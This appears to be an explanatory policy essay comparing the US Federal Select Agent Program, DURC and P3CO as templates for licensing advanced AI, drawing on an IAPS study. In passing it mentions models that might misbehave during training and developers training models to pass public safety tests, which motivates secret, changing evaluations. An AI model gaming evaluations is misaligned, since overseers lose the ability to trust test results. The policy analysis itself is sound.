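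The certificate covers one site, named agents and specified activities, and lasts for up to three years. The company needs approval before it changes any of these, and inspectors may arrive without warning. A registered laboratory still needs separate permission for three kinds of "restricted experiments": giving certain agents resistance to drugs, making DNA that contains the genes for some highly lethal toxins, and creating hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses.

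A company that skipped registration would be committing a crime. Under *18 USC 175b*, anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years. The same penalty applies to anyone who gives an agent to someone they have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered. Certain people, such as fugitives and those convicted of serious crimes, can get up to ten years for possessing an agent at all. The health department's inspector general can also impose fines.

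Losing its registration is a more likely punishment for a laboratory than prison. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* allows suspension when a breach creates an imminent danger. Officials revoke a registration if the laboratory is unwilling or unable to follow the rules and therefore threatens safety or security. A laboratory must immediately stop all use of the agents covered by a suspension or revocation.

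Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, compared five federal systems for overseeing biological research and found that only the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) applied to research without federal money. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those in FSAP.

### What the IAPS study found in its favour

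*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined what FSAP could teach AI regulators. It drew on published research, government audits and interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked on the programme, and concluded that the programme had probably made the United States safer.

The IAPS researchers were most interested in FSAP's licensing at the research stage. Most licensing systems apply when a company sells or widely uses a product, because that is when a car or financial product can hurt people. FSAP applies as soon as a laboratory obtains a pathogen, because the pathogen could escape or someone could steal it before the research produces anything. The researchers saw a similar danger in AI, since a thief could take a model's weights before its release, and a model might misbehave during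 training. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk models, to avoid placing the same burden on smaller developers.

The evidence that FSAP changed what laboratories did is encouraging but limited. From 2003 to 2016, officials suspended or revoked ten registrations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya considered this fairly high, given that only about 300 organisations were registered in 2016. But it is less than one a year, and nobody knows how many of the ten laboratories would otherwise have had an accident. Officials suspended or revoked none in 2024, which could mean that laboratories were following the rules or that inspectors had become lenient.

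Restricted experiments provide a better test. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories asked the CDC about 113 experiments. Officials found that 20 were restricted and refused 8 of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control. P3CO reviewers objected to a similar share, two of the four proposals they saw. The other 93 experiments submitted to the CDC were not restricted, which suggests that scientists facing a real penalty ask permission when they are unsure, although it could also mean that the definition confused them.

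Laboratories also sent FSAP 273 reports of releases in 2024, and none of the releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory, according to the programme's annual report. No one can tell how many releases went unreported, but the reports show that laboratories can routinely disclose their own mistakes to a regulator that has the power to close them.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that government inspectors could handle technical work. Most of the laboratory staff GAO interviewed thought inspectors had suitable expertise, and many inspectors had doctorates in microbiology or related fields. But their skills varied, and one former inspector told the IAPS researchers that some recruits came straight from university and received five days of training. AI companies pay much more than the government, so an AI regulator would probably have more trouble hiring good inspectors.

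This oversight takes laboratories time and money. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers reported using research money for security upgrades that the rules required. One of the three former officials said a colleague expected to wait a year for registration. Inspectors now take less time, and in 2025 they issued a final report an average of only 19 business days after a visit, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary for that year. But a year's wait for a licence would be a serious problem in AI, because a model can be out of date by then.

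### What the study found against it

FSAP is much weaker on pathogens that do not exist yet. The regulations cover a listed agent even after someone has modified it, but not an unlisted virus that an experiment might make dangerous. All three former officials agreed that the programme handled such risks poorly. The IAPS researchers considered this its main failing, because they thought engineered pathogens could cause the worst disasters and advanced AI posed a similarly uncertain threat.

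In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether the government could replace its list of regulated organisms with predictions, based on genetic sequence, of how dangerous an organism would be. It concluded that scientists could not make such predictions with enough certainty for regulation, and might not be able to for decades or even more than a century. An organism's danger depends partly on the host, the environment and whether a treatment exists. The committee also warned that a method for predicting whether a sequence is dangerous could help someone design a dangerous one.

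Anderson-Samways and Acharya drew the lesson that regulators cannot rely on risk assessments alone if nobody can reliably predict what a new AI model will be able to do. Regulators might need to slow or pause development until the assessments improve, and add several independent safeguards in the meantime.

This comparison with genetics may be too pessimistic. Evaluators can ask a finished AI model to attempt a task, whereas nobody can ethically infect people to find out how well a new virus spreads. But testing a finished model cannot prevent its creation.

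Two later reviews also recommended a more flexible system based on the risk of each activity, but the IAPS researchers found little sign that the government had adopted one. A senior laboratory official who had previously worked at the CDC suggested that this was because inspectors and laboratory staff were afraid they lacked the expertise to assess risks, and CDC officials feared liability if they assessed one wrongly. With a checklist, an official can blame the laboratory for failing to follow it. An AI regulator could have the same incentive to prefer simple tests, even if the tests missed the most serious dangers.

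Checklists also let laboratories prepare for inspections. A study of about 2,250 violations found that surprise visits uncovered more high-risk ones than scheduled visits did. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommended that AI regulators keep some tests secret and change them often, because a developer could train its model to pass a public test. Surprise visits would help less here, since a model trained to pass the test would pass it on any day.

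FSAP does not use outside experts for its inspections, and a case at Dugway, a US Army facility, shows why independent testing might help. Dugway tried to make anthrax samples safe, but its own tests showed that it had not fully succeeded. It ignored the results and shipped the samples. The health department later recommended considering independent tests. An AI developer that tests its own models could ignore a bad result in the same way, unless someone outside the company also receives it.

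Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledged that some of their study's recommendations for AI do not depend on FSAP's record. Specialists had already proposed licences for AI developers, for example, and FSAP mainly shows what such a system could look like. The interviews with three former officials help explain how the programme works, but they are too few to establish how well it works, and people who spent years running a system may overrate it.

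### FSAP beside DURC and P3CO

| | FSAP | DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | P3CO framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A law that applies to anyone holding a listed agent, with some exemptions | Conditions on federal money | Review of proposals for health department money |
| Clarity | High for most listed agents | A clear list of agents, but effects that require judgement | No list, and an undefined trigger |
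| Adaptability | Officials must amend the regulations to add an agent | Officials must change the policy to add an agent | Covers new pathogens automatically |

FSAP has the most legal force and is the clearest, though its list still leaves some doubt because biologists disagree about where one species of microbe ends and another begins. By 2016, such confusion had led to the destruction of microbe collections in 13 documented cases.

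The regulations have a mixed record of adapting. The SARS virus caused an international outbreak in 2003, but laboratories were not required to declare it until December 2012. Officials moved faster after COVID-19, and in November 2021 they restricted experiments that combined its virus with the SARS virus. In January 2024 they proposed a further requirement for restricted experiments (Federal Register, 2024). As of August 2026, the health department had not amended its section on restricted experiments since 2021.

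P3CO could cover a new pathogen immediately, but only if an official recognised the danger and the researcher was seeking funding from the health department. The White House could rewrite the funding policies more quickly and easily than Congress could rewrite a law, but this also made them unstable. Laboratories have worked under the basic FSAP system since 2002, while the wider rules on dangerous research have changed repeatedly.

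The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) would not have resolved the best-known disputes over gain-of-function research. A laboratory must register before it works with dangerous bird flu viruses, but it does not need separate permission from the health department just to make them more transmissible. Boston University would not have needed permission for its hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus either, because that virus is not on the program's list.

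Canada has tried to combine legal force with wider coverage. Its laboratories need a licence to work with human pathogens, whoever pays for the research. The IAPS researchers found that this system covers gain-of-function work. To get a licence for research, a laboratory must explain how it will control the risks, including those from dual-use work. Canada also has stricter rules for a list of especially dangerous agents, but work with those agents makes up only 0.2 per cent of the work it regulates.

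The Canadian system shows that a government can enforce a rule that is not limited to a list. The rule may still be unclear, because laboratories have to judge which research is risky, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya had little evidence of how good those judgements are. They preferred the Canadian system to FSAP as a model for AI because it combines fixed rules for known dangers with judgement about new ones.

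### What an FSAP for AI would look like

An AI version of FSAP would require a developer to obtain a licence before training or holding certain models. Employees with access to the weights would need background checks, and inspectors could arrive unannounced to examine security and test results. The developer would need separate permission for especially risky work, such as fine-tuning a capable model for hacking. FSAP allows transfers only between registered organisations and with prior approval, so copying its rules strictly would also prevent developers from publishing the weights of any listed model.

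The difficulty would be deciding what to put on the list. Regulators could list models that have already shown a dangerous ability. That rule would be clear, but it would apply too late to control the models' training. They could instead list models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer would know in advance whether it had to apply, but as methods improved, smaller models would gain the same abilities without being covered. A rule covering any model "likely" to become dangerous would avoid both problems, but it would bring back the vagueness of P3CO.

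The claim that better precedents exist is only partly true. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) is a better template for enforcement, because it gives a regulator power over private laboratories and the means to find out what they are doing. But it is no better as a template for deciding which future AI models are dangerous. Its rules are clear mainly because they cover dangers that scientists already know about.

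Politics is also an obstacle. Congress created the strongest parts of FSAP only after terrorist attacks had killed people, and the IAPS researchers wondered whether AI would need a similar shock. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the most advanced developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. But by mid-November Congress had not passed a law giving any agency broad powers over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

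### The case for learning from the flawed rules

Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted to apply DURC to AI despite seeing many faults in it. They thought the biological version had become too bureaucratic, that its benefits and risks were hard to compare, and that DURC would have little power over privately funded AI companies. They still valued it as a way to raise political awareness, and hoped it would also help divide responsibility among everyone involved, from the people who choose the training data to the final user.

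The argument about awareness is weaker now than in 2023, because governments and developers already discuss the dangers of advanced AI openly. The argument about dividing responsibility is more durable, but responsibility has to be divided carefully, as the missing reports and records from the EcoHealth grant showed. An AI rule that divides responsibility should therefore name one person or company that must act when something goes wrong, as the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) does with its Responsible Official.

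Batalis is sceptical for a different reason. She thinks safeguards on AI models can prevent only some kinds of biological harm and should be "one tool in a larger safety toolkit". She distinguishes planning a dangerous experiment from doing the physical work, and points out that much of the information a chatbot provides was already available elsewhere. Controls on materials and laboratories would help whether or not an attacker used AI. This is a good argument for keeping FSAP and DNA screening, but it has less force for risks such as hacking, where a model can do the damage without a laboratory.

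Batalis also wants the government to define more clearly which biological outcomes it is worried about, and it can learn from the faults of the old rules. The dispute over Boston University's hybrid, for example, arose partly because P3CO's drafters didn't specify a parent strain for comparison. AI companies have a similar problem because they measure uplift against different baselines. Anyone writing an AI threshold could fix this with one sentence naming the tools and the year that evaluators must use for comparison.
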